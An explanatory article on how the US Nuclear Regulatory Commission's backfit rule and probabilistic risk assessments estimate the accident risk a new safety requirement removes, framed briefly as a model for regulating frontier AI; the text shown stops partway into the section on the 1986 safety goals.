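# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Estimates the Risk a Safety Rule Removes, and What Frontier AI Would Need to Do the Same

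## What the NRC must show before it imposes a new safety requirement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, licenses civilian nuclear reactors and oversees their safety. Its staff of engineers, lawyers and analysts drafts rules, and a handful of Commissioners vote on them. Most American power reactors began operating decades ago, and engineers have since learned a good deal about how reactors fail. As a result, the staff often think a plant should be safer even though it meets every requirement that applied when its owner got the license.

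The backfit rule, section 50.109 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits when the NRC may impose a backfit, which is a new or changed requirement for a facility that already has its license. Unless an exception applies, the NRC must first find that the backfit would make the public substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. To support those findings, NRC staff estimate how much the requirement would lower the yearly chance of a severe accident and put a dollar value on the harm avoided. Anyone claiming that a rule for another dangerous technology, such as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), removes a known amount of risk needs the same kind of estimate.

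### From a hot core to a dose of radiation

The core of a reactor is a set of fuel bundles standing under water in a steel vessel. Each bundle holds long, thin metal tubes full of uranium pellets. Uranium atoms split, the water carries off the heat, and the resulting steam drives a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output, or around 200 megawatts in a large plant. It falls to about 1 percent within a few hours and then declines slowly, so water must keep moving over the fuel for days and weeks afterwards.

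If every means of supplying water fails, the water in the vessel boils away and leaves the fuel dry. The tubes around it overheat and burst. At higher temperatures, their zirconium alloy reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. Eventually the fuel melts, and it may melt through the bottom of the vessel. In most of the severe accidents that analysts study in American reactors, the fuel keeps producing heat after cooling is lost, whether the cause is a broken pipe, a loss of electric power, or an earthquake that disables several pumps at once.

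Molten fuel gives off radioactive gases, iodine and cesium. The last barrier between these and the public is the containment, a thick shell of steel or reinforced concrete that encloses the reactor and its cooling pipes. A core melt is always a financial disaster for the plant's owner, but only some core melts are disasters for the people living nearby. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of the core melted, and the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside. At Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan in 2011, three cores melted, the containments leaked, and the authorities evacuated well over 100,000 people.

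This is why the NRC uses more than one measure of risk. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the core badly enough that a release could affect public health. A CDF of 5 in 100,000 per year means one expected accident of this kind for every 20,000 years of reactor operation, or one every 200 years across a fleet of 100 similar reactors. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the expected number of large releases per reactor per year that occur before people nearby can be protected. LERF is normally much lower than CDF, because the containment often holds, or holds long enough for people to evacuate. A release of the same size two days later, after everyone nearby had left, would not count toward LERF, even though it would contaminate the same land.

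The NRC measures the harm from a release in person-rem, a unit of collective dose, because neither frequency captures it. A rem measures the radiation dose to one person, and the average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources. Collective dose is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, so a thousand people at 1 rem each make 1,000 person-rem, and so do a hundred thousand people at 0.01 rem each. Treating those two cases as equally bad assumes that harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses, which some radiation scientists dispute.

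### The two findings

*§ 50.109 Backfitting*, in the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), gives the current wording of the backfit rule and dates the latest amendment to July 2024. The rule defines "backfit" broadly to include changes to a plant's equipment and design, and to the procedures or organization needed to run it. These changes can result from a new regulation or just a new staff interpretation of an old one.

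Under paragraph (a)(3), the Commission must make two findings based on a documented analysis. The first is that the backfit brings a "substantial increase in the overall protection of the public health and safety" or of the common defense and security. The second is that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for the facility.

These are separate tests, and a proposal can pass either one and fail the other. A very cheap measure that achieves almost nothing fails the first, however favorable its ratio of benefit to cost. *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (NUREG/BR-0058, 2004 edition), the agency's handbook for such analyses, defines "substantial" as "important or significant in a large amount, extent, or degree". The Commission does not ordinarily expect to require improvements with a small benefit, whatever they cost. But the standard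 should not lead the staff to reject worthwhile improvements whose costs are justified, and they may make a qualitative case that an increase is substantial, for instance by citing consistency with international standards or widespread industry practice. The first test has therefore never been purely numerical, though the NRC does use numerical screens derived from its 1986 safety goals, a policy on how small the risk from reactors should be compared with other risks people face.

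Paragraph (c) lists nine factors for the analysis and also requires the Commission to consider how to schedule the backfit around other activities at the plant. The first two factors are what the backfit is meant to achieve and what the licensee would have to do. The next three are the potential change in risk to the public from an accidental release, the effect on plant workers' radiation exposure, and the costs of installation and upkeep, including downtime. The sixth is how making the plant more complex would affect safety. The last three are the burden on the NRC's resources, differences between plants in type, design or age, and whether the backfit is interim or final.

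Two of these cover ways that added equipment can create risk. A new valve can stick. Workers who install hardware in a radioactive part of the plant are certain to receive a dose, while the public gains a small reduction in the probability of a much larger one.

Only the third factor directly concerns accident risk, and section 50.109 contains no numerical test for it. The Commission is to consider "information available" on the factors "as may be appropriate". The numbers come from policy and guidance. In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists the ways an accident can happen and calculates the expected frequency and consequences of each. Under that policy, according to the draft fifth revision of the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the staff is to use PRA, where appropriate, to support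 new requirements under the backfit rule. A future Commission could change that practice without amending the regulation.

The regulation itself may also change. The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order of May 2025, but the summary of major provisions in its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes no amendment to section 50.109. The final version is due in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

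### Where cost does not decide

Under paragraph (a)(4), the NRC staff need not show that a backfit substantially increases protection, or weigh the increase against its cost, in three cases. In the first, the backfit is needed to bring a plant into compliance with its license, with NRC rules or orders, or with the owner's written commitments. In the second, it is needed for adequate protection, the level of safety that the law requires regardless of cost. In the third, the NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection counts as adequate. In all three cases, the staff write a documented evaluation that gives the objectives, the reasons and the basis for using the exception. If the danger is urgent, they can act first and write the evaluation afterwards.

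Under paragraph (a)(5), the Commission must always impose a backfit that is necessary for adequate protection, regardless of cost. If there are several ways to reach adequate protection, the licensee ordinarily picks one. If the NRC has to prescribe a particular way, it may consider cost when choosing it, provided the plant still reaches the required level.

Whether the NRC must calculate a repair's benefit therefore depends on how it first classifies the repair. Suppose a review finds a weakness in the backup power supply at twenty plants. If the Commission judges that the plants fall short of adequate protection, the owners must pay for the repair, and nobody has to work out how much risk it removes. If the Commission judges that the plants are already adequately safe, the same repair needs an analysis, and the NRC cannot require it if the calculated benefit is too small. The regulation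 sets no numerical threshold between the two cases. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), an NRC staff guide, reports that many of the bulletins, generic letters and regulatory guides that the NRC had treated as backfits since 1985 went out without a backfit analysis, because the staff considered them necessary for adequate protection or compliance. Risk calculations govern only the remaining cases, which are improvements to plants that the agency already regards as safe enough to run.

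The exception for compliance has become less absolute. In 1990 Allison and colleagues wrote that the NRC does not consider cost in such cases. Doane (2020), the agency's top staff official, told the Commissioners in *Draft Final NUREG/BR-0058, Revision 5, Regulatory Analysis Guidelines* that the new draft of the handbook discussed "the consideration of cost for compliance backfitting", in line with an internal directive they had approved in 2019. The regulation still does not require a finding that the costs of a compliance backfit are justified, but adequate protection is now the only case in which one can safely say that cost plays no part in deciding whether to act.

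### What the courts said about cost

The exceptions took their present form because of two lawsuits by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group and longtime critic of the NRC. The first challenged the backfit rule that the agency adopted in 1985. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit struck down that rule. According to Allison and colleagues, it did so because the judges could not tell from the rule whether the NRC meant to consider economic cost when it ensured or redefined adequate protection.

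That ambiguity made the rule unlawful under the Atomic Energy Act, the statute under which the NRC licenses reactors. On the court's reading, the Act requires the Commission to ensure adequate protection, and the Commission may not consider cost when deciding what level of protection is adequate or whether a plant must meet it. The court did not take adequate protection to mean zero risk. Above that level, the Commission may, but need not, require more safety, and it may consider cost when deciding whether to do so.

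The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 and stated the exceptions plainly. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing among other things that the agency had still not defined adequate protection. On July 25, 1989, the same court rejected the challenge and held the revised rule "facially valid", meaning valid as written. According to the summary in ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), the NRC had responded to the weaknesses of the 1985 version by clarifying its ambiguities. The court kept its earlier position that the NRC may not consider cost in ensuring adequate protection but may consider it when requiring anything more, and it accepted that the new rule complied. It also allowed the Commission to judge case by case what protection is adequate.

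Because adequate protection has no fixed standard, the NRC can respond to a danger that nobody has quantified by declaring that adequate protection requires a response. It also means that outsiders have nothing fixed to check a refusal to act against.

### Regulatory analysis and backfit analysis

NRC documents often contain both a regulatory analysis and a backfit analysis, sometimes in the same pages, so the two are easy to confuse. A regulatory analysis sets out a proposed action's alternatives, costs and benefits. The NRC prepares one for nearly any general action that would change how licensees use their resources, including guidance and requests from the staff. Senior managers can shorten or waive it, for example for an urgent order. A backfit analysis is narrower and has more legal force. The NRC must prepare one when it wants to change something at a facility that the backfit rule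 protects, unless one of the rule's exceptions applies. The analysis must end in the two findings.

The difference is clearest when a rule requires nothing of existing plants. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new licensing framework that applicants for new plants may choose to use. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) estimates a net saving of about $152 million over 66 years, at a discount rate of 7 percent. It quantifies only the operating costs of the industry and the NRC. It doesn't need to quantify a reduction in accident risk, because the case for the rule rests on savings. When the NRC wants to add a requirement to licensed plants, however, the change in risk is central. The staff then usually write one document that serves as both the regulatory analysis and the analysis required by section 50.109, and the handbook has a checklist showing where in a regulatory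 analysis each item from that section belongs.

The handbook is older than the present backfit rule. The NRC began analyzing costs and benefits voluntarily in 1976 and issued its first guidelines for this work, then called value-impact analysis, in 1977. In 1981 President Reagan ordered executive agencies to prepare such analyses for major rules. The order did not bind the NRC, an independent agency, but the NRC chose to follow its spirit and published the first NUREG/BR-0058 in January 1983. Revision 1, in 1984, incorporated a new technical handbook. Revision 2, in 1995, took account of the backfit rule and the 1986 safety goals, and a fuller technical handbook came out in 1997. Revision 3, in 2000, addressed how to count the industry's voluntary safety measures, and Revision 4, in September 2004, added more on uncertainty. Staff then drafted Revision 5 to merge the guidelines with the 1997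 handbook and improve the treatment of hard-to-quantify factors. They sent it to the Commissioners in March 2018 and sent a revised version in January 2020.

Revision 5 is not in force as final guidance, although one copy in circulation has "Final Report" on its cover. In May 2024 the Commission's Secretary recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024) that the Commission had approved the staff's request to withdraw the draft. The staff were to update it to match the White House budget office's 2023 instructions on regulatory analysis, combine it with its appendices, and take public comment on the whole. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the withdrawal of those instructions, so the update no longer has that standard to meet. Revision 4, from 2004, appears to be the last edition that the NRC issued in final form, but the NRC has continued to use Revision 5. In March 2026 it took its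 list of costs and benefits for Part 53 from Revision 5, which it described as "issued January 2020", the date of the draft that the Commission had let the staff withdraw. It is therefore useful to check which revision an NRC analysis cites.

"Voluntarily" now needs a qualification, because an executive order of February 2025 extended White House review of significant rules to independent agencies. The NRC's final rule on reactor designs already authorized by other federal departments has a section on that review, separate from its sections on regulatory analysis and backfitting. A tracker by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists reviews of 56 days for a proposed rule on microreactors and 211 days for one on fusion machines. The order doesn't change the two findings under section 50.109, but the NRC is no longer the only body that checks its calculations.

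### From a rule to a dollar figure

When no exception applies, the NRC estimates how the rule would change the plant, how that would change the frequency of accidents and then the releases, how much harm would be averted, and what averting it is worth in dollars. Each estimate is used to calculate the next, mostly by multiplication, so a tenfold error in one usually makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten.

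An invented case shows how they fit together. Suppose a rule makes plants install a cooling pump that needs no electricity. At a plant that already has one, nothing changes and the benefit is zero, which is why the analysis has to start from a baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule. At a plant without one, say that the pump lowers the core damage frequency from 5 to 4 in 100,000 per year. The next figure is the conditional containment failure probability: the chance that the containment fails early or is bypassed, given core damage. If that is one in ten, the pump prevents one release per million years of operation. If a release would expose the surrounding population to 3 million person-rem, then

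*averted dose = 0.000001 releases per year × 3,000,000 person-rem = 3 person-rem per year*

or 60 person-rem over the twenty years that the plant has left to run. The analyst multiplies this by a dollar value per person-rem, adds the expected savings in property damage and cleanup, discounts the part that lies in the future, and compares the total with the price of the pump.

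## Plant risk models: calculating how much a rule lowers the frequency of core damage

In the invented cooling pump example, the core damage frequency fell from 5 to 4 in 100,000 per year. Analysts can't get figures like these by counting accidents, because American power reactors have run for a few thousand reactor-years in total, and only Three Mile Island has lost a large part of a full-sized core. That record is too short to distinguish 5 in 100,000 from 4, or to show how much one pump contributed. Analysts instead start from events that are common enough to count, such as a diesel generator failing to start, and combine them in a PRA.

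PRAs rest on a definition of risk that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published in 1981, as the NRC notes in Revision 5 of its guidelines. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, Appendix H to Revision 5, explains how to use PRAs in rulemaking. Revision 5 is a draft that the Commission let the staff withdraw in 2024. The presidential order of May 2025 covers guidance as well as regulations, and its deadline for final versions is 18 months after signing, in November 2026, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The basic arithmetic is decades older than these documents and doesn't depend on which edition is in force. It may soon matter to more decisions, since the July 2026 proposal includes what Power Magazine describes as risk-informed alternatives to long-standing prescriptive requirements.

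### Event trees

A PRA begins with a list of initiating events, which are upsets that disrupt normal operation and require a response from the plant's safety systems or operators. Examples include a broken pipe, a fire, or a storm that cuts the plant off from the electric grid. Analysts group similar causes and apply the same methods and data within each group. They also decide what the model covers. It can include only the reactor core or also the spent fuel pool, and only full-power operation or also the weeks when the plant is shut down for refueling. Most models concentrate on the core.

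For each initiating event, the analyst draws an event tree. The tree splits at every system or human action that could stop the accident, with one branch for success and another for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends in either a safe plant or core damage.

Suppose a plant loses offsite power, the grid supply that runs its safety pumps. If at least one of its two diesel generators starts and keeps running, the pumps continue cooling the fuel and the sequence ends safely. If both generators fail, the plant is in a station blackout, the subject of a 1988 NRC rule. The core is then damaged unless workers restore power before the batteries run down and the water boils away. This small event tree has three paths, one of which ends in core damage.

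### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

"Both generators fail" is a single branch of the event tree, but it can happen in many ways. To find them, the analyst draws a fault tree, working backwards from the failed system to its causes. The lowest level of the tree contains basic events, such as the failure of one component or a mistake by one operator. Logic gates show how these events combine to make the system fail. Generator A fails if its engine does not start *or* if someone has left its cooling valve shut *or* if mechanics have taken it apart that day. The plant loses its diesel supply only if generator A *and* generator B fail.

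The analyst then links the fault trees to the event tree, which reveals dependencies between systems. If one pump supplies cooling water to both generators, its failure appears as a basic event under each of them, and the linked model shows that this failure alone would stop both. An engineer who looked at each generator separately could easily miss this.

Software searches the linked trees for minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that together cause core damage, but would not if any one of them were removed. The NRC uses SAPHIRE for this search, a program that Idaho National Laboratory develops and maintains. A full plant model contains an enormous number of combinations, so SAPHIRE discards those with a probability below a cutoff that the analyst chooses.

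The frequency of a minimal cut set is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the other events in it. The analyst adds up the frequencies of the cut sets in a sequence to get the sequence's frequency, then adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the CDF.

Suppose the plant loses offsite power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Each diesel generator fails 3 percent of the time, and in 20 percent of blackouts workers do not restore power in time. If the generators fail independently, the first cut set has a frequency of

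*0.03 losses of power per year × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.54 in 100,000 per year*

But the generators may not be independent. They may run on the same contaminated fuel, or the same mechanic may have set both of them wrongly. A common-cause failure is the failure of several backup components from one shared cause, and here its probability is 0.001. The second cut set is therefore

*0.03 losses of power per year × 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.60 in 100,000 per year*

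Together they give a core damage frequency of about 1.1 in 100,000 per year from this initiating event. The shared cause is thirty times less likely than the failure of any one generator, but it accounts for just over half of the total.

### Where the numbers come from

The frequency of losing offsite power is the easiest of these inputs to support with data. Analysts divide the number of times plants have lost offsite power by the number of reactor-years. At a frequency of 0.03 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would add about three events to the data each year.

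Much of the evidence on diesel generator reliability comes from tests. Plants typically start each generator about once a month, so the fleet accumulates thousands of starts within a couple of years. A brief test strains a generator less than running for a full day after a hurricane, so analysts need separate data on failures during long runs.

The probability of a common-cause failure is harder to estimate because a plant can operate for its whole life without one shared cause disabling both of its generators. Analysts therefore pool events from many plants and estimate what fraction of failures are shared. A common-cause probability of 0.001, compared with 0.03 for a single generator failing, means that roughly one failure in thirty also disables the other generator. That fraction depends on how analysts classified old incident reports. For example, if bad lubricant stopped one generator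 and then the other a week later, an analyst has to decide whether to count that as a common-cause failure.

The 20 percent chance of failing to restore power is based on records of how long past outages lasted and a calculation of how long the reactor can go without power before its fuel is damaged. For such calculations, analysts have used MELCOR, a program that the NRC and Sandia National Laboratories develop for simulating severe accidents. The chance also depends on what people do. Human-reliability models start from a basic rate of error and adjust it for factors such as time pressure, stress, training and the quality of the written procedure. Exercises in control-room simulators give these models some support, but few crews have faced a real blackout.

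The NRC tells analysts not to give a plant credit for a system that has no reliability data. This is cautious when judging whether the plant is safe enough, but it can overstate how much risk a new rule would remove. If the omitted system is a working backup, leaving it out makes the existing risk look higher, so the rule appears to remove more risk than it would.

### Putting a rule into the model

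To estimate the effect of a rule, the analyst identifies which inputs it would change and estimates each one before and after. The model is then run twice, once as a base case and once as an adjusted case, and the rule gets credit for the difference:

*reduction in CDF = CDF in the base case − CDF in the adjusted case*

If the rule requires a third power source that fails 10 percent of the time, core damage takes one more failure, so the analyst multiplies the frequency of each cut set by 0.1. The core damage frequency drops from 1.14 to 0.11 in 100,000 per year, a reduction of about 1.0 in 100,000 per year.

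If the analyst had left out common-cause failure, the base case would have been 0.54 and the reduction 0.49, about half as large. The plant would have looked safer and the rule less worthwhile.

The larger figure is correct only if whatever disables both generators does not also disable the third source. That might be true of a gas turbine with its own fuel, but it might not be true of a third diesel of the same model, filled from the same tank and serviced by the same crew. If the shared cause always disables all three, adding the third source does not lower the frequency of the second cut set.

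| Core damage per 100,000 years, after loss of offsite power | Two generators | Independent third source | Third source with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators fail separately | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Generators fail from a shared cause | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.14 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Reduction from the rule | | 1.03 | 0.49 |

Both versions of the third source fail 10 percent of the time when tested alone, but one removes twice as much risk as the other. A rule that specified only how reliable the new equipment must be would not guarantee the benefit the analyst calculated.

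The NRC warns that new equipment can also create cut sets that the base case did not contain. Comparing only the old cut sets before and after the change will miss the new ones, so the analyst has to alter the structure of the model. Suppose the third source connects to the plant through a switchboard that the diesel generators also use, and a fault there, with a probability of 0.0002, blocks all three. The new cut set adds 0.12 in 100,000 per year, which doubles the remaining risk and reduces the gain from 1.03 to 0.91 in 100,000 per year.

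The evidence is usually weaker for the adjusted case than for the base case. The NRC observes that existing data normally cover the plant as it is, "leaving only engineering judgment for arriving at adjusted-case values". The 10 percent in this example is such a judgment, because the analyst has to choose it before any plant has installed the equipment. The NRC suggests seeking agreement among several experts and checking their figure against values typical of PRAs. In this example, a moderate error in that figure changes the result much less than an error about the shared cause would. If the third source actually fails 20 percent of the time, the rule still removes 0.91 in 100,000.

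### From core damage to a release and to harm

The example calculates a Level 1 result. A Level 1 PRA runs from the initiating event to core damage, and its main product is the CDF. A Level 2 PRA continues to the release of radioactive material from the containment. A Level 3 PRA also covers doses, illness, contaminated land and economic loss beyond the site boundary.

To get from Level 1 to Level 2, analysts group the core-damage sequences that leave the plant in a similar condition, for instance with the vessel at high pressure and the containment sprays not working. Each group starts a second event tree, whose branches cover what happens to the melting fuel and the containment. Analysts then sort the paths that end in a release into categories by how much escapes and when. LERF comes from the categories that are both large and early, so an analyst who needs only LERF can use a limited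 Level 2 model. Analysts use most of these groupings because simulating every sequence separately would take far too long.

Level 3 attaches a consequence to each release category. The risk is the sum, over all categories, of frequency times consequence:

*R = P₁C₁ + P₂C₂ + P₃C₃ + …*

where each *P* is a frequency and each *C* is the harm if that release occurs. In *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the NRC (1994) cautioned that a total of this kind gives a simple message that can mislead, because it hides the separate frequencies and consequences. A release of 1,000 person-rem expected every thousand years and one of 1 million person-rem expected every million years both contribute 1 person-rem per year.

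An earlier draft of the NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* shows how much results can differ between levels for one plant, Salem in New Jersey. Salem's CDF from internal events, which are accidents that begin with the plant's own equipment, was 4.8 in 100,000 per year. Loss of ventilation in the area that houses the plant's controls contributed the most, at 37 percent, followed by loss of offsite power at 17 percent. Accidents that began with a ruptured steam generator tube contributed 6 percent.

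However, releases through ruptured steam generator tubes contributed 41 percent of the estimated population dose. Steam generators are large heat exchangers full of thin tubes, and radioactive material that escapes through a broken tube can bypass the containment. The two percentages do not describe exactly the same accidents, since a tube can also rupture after the core has started to melt. Even so, a regulator looking only at Level 1 would have ranked tube ruptures well below other problems.

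The Salem figures also show the most that any one repair could lower the CDF. Accidents that began with a loss of offsite power contributed 0.81 in 100,000 per year, so even a backup supply that never failed could not remove more than that from them. The third source in the invented example removes more because the invented plant had more of this risk to begin with.

For most rules, the staff do not need to rerun all three levels. If a rule changes only how often accidents happen, they can reuse existing estimates of the harm each one would cause. If it changes what happens after the core melts, as a filter on a containment vent would, they need new consequence calculations as well.

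### The Reactor Safety Study and NUREG-1150

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The method came to nuclear regulation with the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the NRC published in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study. A single fault tree for a whole reactor proved unmanageable, so the team used event trees to lay out the accident sequences and fault trees for the systems within them, a structure the NRC's models still have.

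The study examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent about a hundred plants. It found that small leaks, routine upsets and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which safety reviews had focused on. Reviewers appointed by the NRC endorsed the method in 1978 but thought the study had greatly understated its uncertainties.

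The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, appeared in final form in 1990 and covered five plants. Its analysts used panels of experts to estimate quantities they could not determine from data or physics, such as how a containment would behave under an untested load. They then carried the uncertainty in those estimates through the whole calculation. NUREG-1150 and studies that grew out of it became the main source for the NRC's 1997 technical handbook, and through it for many later regulatory analyses.

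By then many more models were available. In 1988 the NRC had asked every licensee to search its own plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and the effort produced 74 PRAs representing 106 plants. One repeated finding was that the weaknesses differed a great deal from plant to plant, which makes it harder to estimate a rule's effect on all plants from a few of them.

### Using one result for a class of plants

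A new rule usually applies to dozens of reactors, and the staff rarely have time to model each one in detail. In Revision 5, the NRC estimates that about 300 hours, or roughly two months' work for one person, are enough for many regulatory analyses. The analyst therefore defines the class of plants the rule would affect, picks one or more existing PRAs to represent it, and justifies the choice.

If the chosen model is out of date, the analyst should first add any safety improvements that plants have made since. Suppose the plants in the example already have portable generators that work half of the time. The base case is then 0.57 in 100,000 per year instead of 1.14, and the third source lowers it by 0.51. The NRC has no formal procedure for tracking how one improvement reduces the value of another, and asks the staff for a "best effort".

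The staff can also use the NRC's own Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which cover every operating plant. They let the agency check a licensee's calculations without depending on the licensee's model. The models use a standard set of event trees and standard data, which analysts can adjust for a particular plant. This makes plants easier to compare, though the fault trees are generally less detailed than those in licensees' PRAs.

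In 2009 NRC staff and industry experts reviewed only two SPAR models, one for each main reactor type. They concluded that, given the limits on resources and on access to the owners' data, the models were an appropriate way to check an owner's PRA and raise questions about it. The staff routinely update about six models a year, so updating them all probably takes around a decade. Only some plants have SPAR models for external events or for shutdown.

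For a first screening, analysts can use Table 2-2 in Revision 5, which gives averages and ranges for plants grouped by reactor type and containment. Most of the data come from license renewals, in which owners have to consider possible improvements against severe accidents. Pressurized-water reactors keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling, while boiling-water reactors let it turn to steam in the vessel. Some containments rely mainly on size and strength, and others use baskets of ice or a pool of water to condense escaping steam.

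| Reactor and containment | CDF, internal events: average (range) | LERF, internal events: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water, dry, ambient pressure | 3.9 (0.16–7.7) | 0.41 (0.018–0.80) |
| Pressurized water, dry, below atmospheric pressure | 2.1 (0.40–3.8) | 0.14 (0.074–0.21) |
| Pressurized water, ice condenser | 3.9 (2.8–5.0) | 0.43 (0.26–0.59) |
| Boiling water, Mark I | 2.3 (0.19–4.5) | 0.53 (0.0062–1.1) |
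| Boiling water, Mark II | 3.0 (0.20–5.8) | 0.056 (0.014–0.098) |
| Boiling water, Mark III (one plant) | 0.29 | 0.011 |

*All figures are per 100,000 reactor-years.*

The ranges matter at least as much as the averages. In the first row, the highest CDF is 48 times the lowest. A rule that cut CDF by a tenth at every plant in that class would remove 0.77 in 100,000 per year at the plant with the highest CDF and 0.016 at the plant with the lowest. The newest designs have even less risk to remove. Table 2-2 lists the AP1000, a recent pressurized-water design, with a CDF of 0.024 in 100,000 per year for internal events at power.

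In every row that has a range, for both CDF and LERF, the "average" is the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, to within rounding. This would be very unlikely if the staff had averaged all the plants, so they appear to have averaged only the two extremes. If so, the figure does not show where most plants lie, and one unusual plant could change it a lot.

When the staff have time for a fuller analysis, the NRC recommends repeating the calculation for different plants and sites to see how much the results differ from the representative case. For a quick screening, it suggests using the highest CDF in the class and the worst known consequences instead of averages. If the rule still reduces risk too little under those assumptions, the staff can drop it with some confidence, but a pass shows only that the rule deserves a closer look.

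### Earthquakes, floods and fires

Table 2-2 covers internal events only. External events, such as earthquakes, floods and high winds, come from outside the plant's systems, though NRC practice often counts fires among them. The NRC staff collected license-renewal analyses for 82 reactors and found that the total CDF, including external events, was between 1.2 and 12 times the internal-events figure, with an average of 3.2 times.

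Multiplying an average from Table 2-2 by 3.2 can give a badly wrong result. For the first class of plants, it would give 12.5 in 100,000 per year. The NRC also reproduces estimates for 61 reactors from a 2016 report, and most of these estimates already include external events. Their mean is about 5 in 100,000 per year, and the highest is about 10 in 100,000.

One problem is that a plant can have a high multiplier because its internal risk is low. For example, if one plant has an internal CDF of 1 in a million, another has 10 in a million, and both have a total CDF of 12 in a million, their multipliers are 12 and 1.2. Multiplying the average multiplier (6.6) by the average internal CDF (5.5 in a million) gives 36 in a million, but the average total CDF is 12 in a million.

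Multiplying the *reduction* from a rule is even riskier. With a factor of 3.2, the third power source would remove 3.3 in 100,000 per year instead of 1.03, but only if it worked as well after an earthquake as after an ordinary grid failure. An earthquake strong enough to bring down the power lines might also damage the generators, the third source and the road that repair crews would use. The analyst has to check, for each system in the model, whether the same event would disable it. Models of external events are often less thorough than those of internal ones, so the NRC advises adding qualitative arguments to the numbers.

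### Means and uncertainty distributions

The NRC separates two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from chance, since even someone who knew that a generator fails to start exactly 3 percent of the time could not predict whether it will start tomorrow. The probabilities in a PRA already describe this kind. The second comes from lack of knowledge, which might concern an input (the generator's true failure rate might be 1 percent or 6 percent), the way the model represents the plant, or accidents that nobody thought to include.

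For uncertain inputs, analysts use a Monte Carlo calculation. They replace each number with a probability distribution that describes how plausible different values are. The computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. To estimate the uncertainty in a rule's effect, it should use the same draws for the base case and the adjusted case and record the difference each time. This gives a distribution of possible reductions in core damage frequency.

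The NRC asks for the mean of that distribution and an estimate of the uncertainty. The mean suits cost-benefit analysis because the expected harm averted is an average over all the possibilities, including unlikely ones in which the risk is very high. Multiplying the average inputs doesn't always give the correct mean. Suppose two identical generators share a failure rate that the analyst considers equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. The average rate is 3 percent, which squared gives 0.0009. But the chance that both fail is 0.0001 in one case and 0.0025 in the other, for an average of 0.0013. The computer gets the correct average only if it uses the same draw for both generators.

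In simpler analyses, the staff apply an error factor to the best estimate of the reduction to get high and low values. Past analyses have used factors of 5 to 10 or more. In the lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve common in risk studies, multiplying the median by the error factor gives the 95th percentile, and dividing the median by it gives the 5th. Suppose the third power source has a mean reduction of 1.0 in 100,000 per year and an error factor of 10. The median is then 0.38 in 100,000 per year, and the middle 90 percent of the distribution runs from 0.04 to 3.8. The true reduction has about a three in four chance of being smaller than the mean, because a small probability of a very large reduction pulls the mean upward.

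Uncertainty about the model itself is harder to express as a probability distribution. Analysts usually vary one assumption at a time, such as whether the third generator shares a weakness with the other two, and see how much the result changes. This shows which assumptions matter, but not how likely each one is to be true.

Accidents missing from the model are a worse problem, because a Monte Carlo calculation samples only what is in the model. Analysts can extend the model, or show separately that something they left out is unimportant, but they can do neither for an accident they have not thought of. The NRC concludes that a regulatory analysis should not be "overly reliant on precise risk quantification alone". For unknown accidents it relies on defense in depth, the practice of keeping several barriers between the fuel and the public so that safety does not depend on any one of them.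 There is dispute over how well the calculated frequencies match the accidents and near misses that reactors have had.

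## The thresholds that decide whether a risk reduction is large enough

In the running example, a third power source lowers a plant's core damage frequency by 1.03 in 100,000 per year. The backfit rule requires a "substantial" increase in protection, but the risk model does not show whether this reduction qualifies. The NRC staff decide that using numerical thresholds, which they derived in several steps from the Commission's 1986 safety goals.

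### The 1986 safety goals

Until the 1980s the NRC licensed reactors without stating how much risk it was accepting. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) recommended numerical goals, and it drafted a trial set in 1980. The ACRS is an independent panel of experts that advises the Commission under the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC proposed its own goals in 1982, began testing a revised version in 1983, and adopted the final policy in August 1986, according to its staff history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

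The policy has two qualitative goals. One is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individual members of the public. The other is that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing technologies, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

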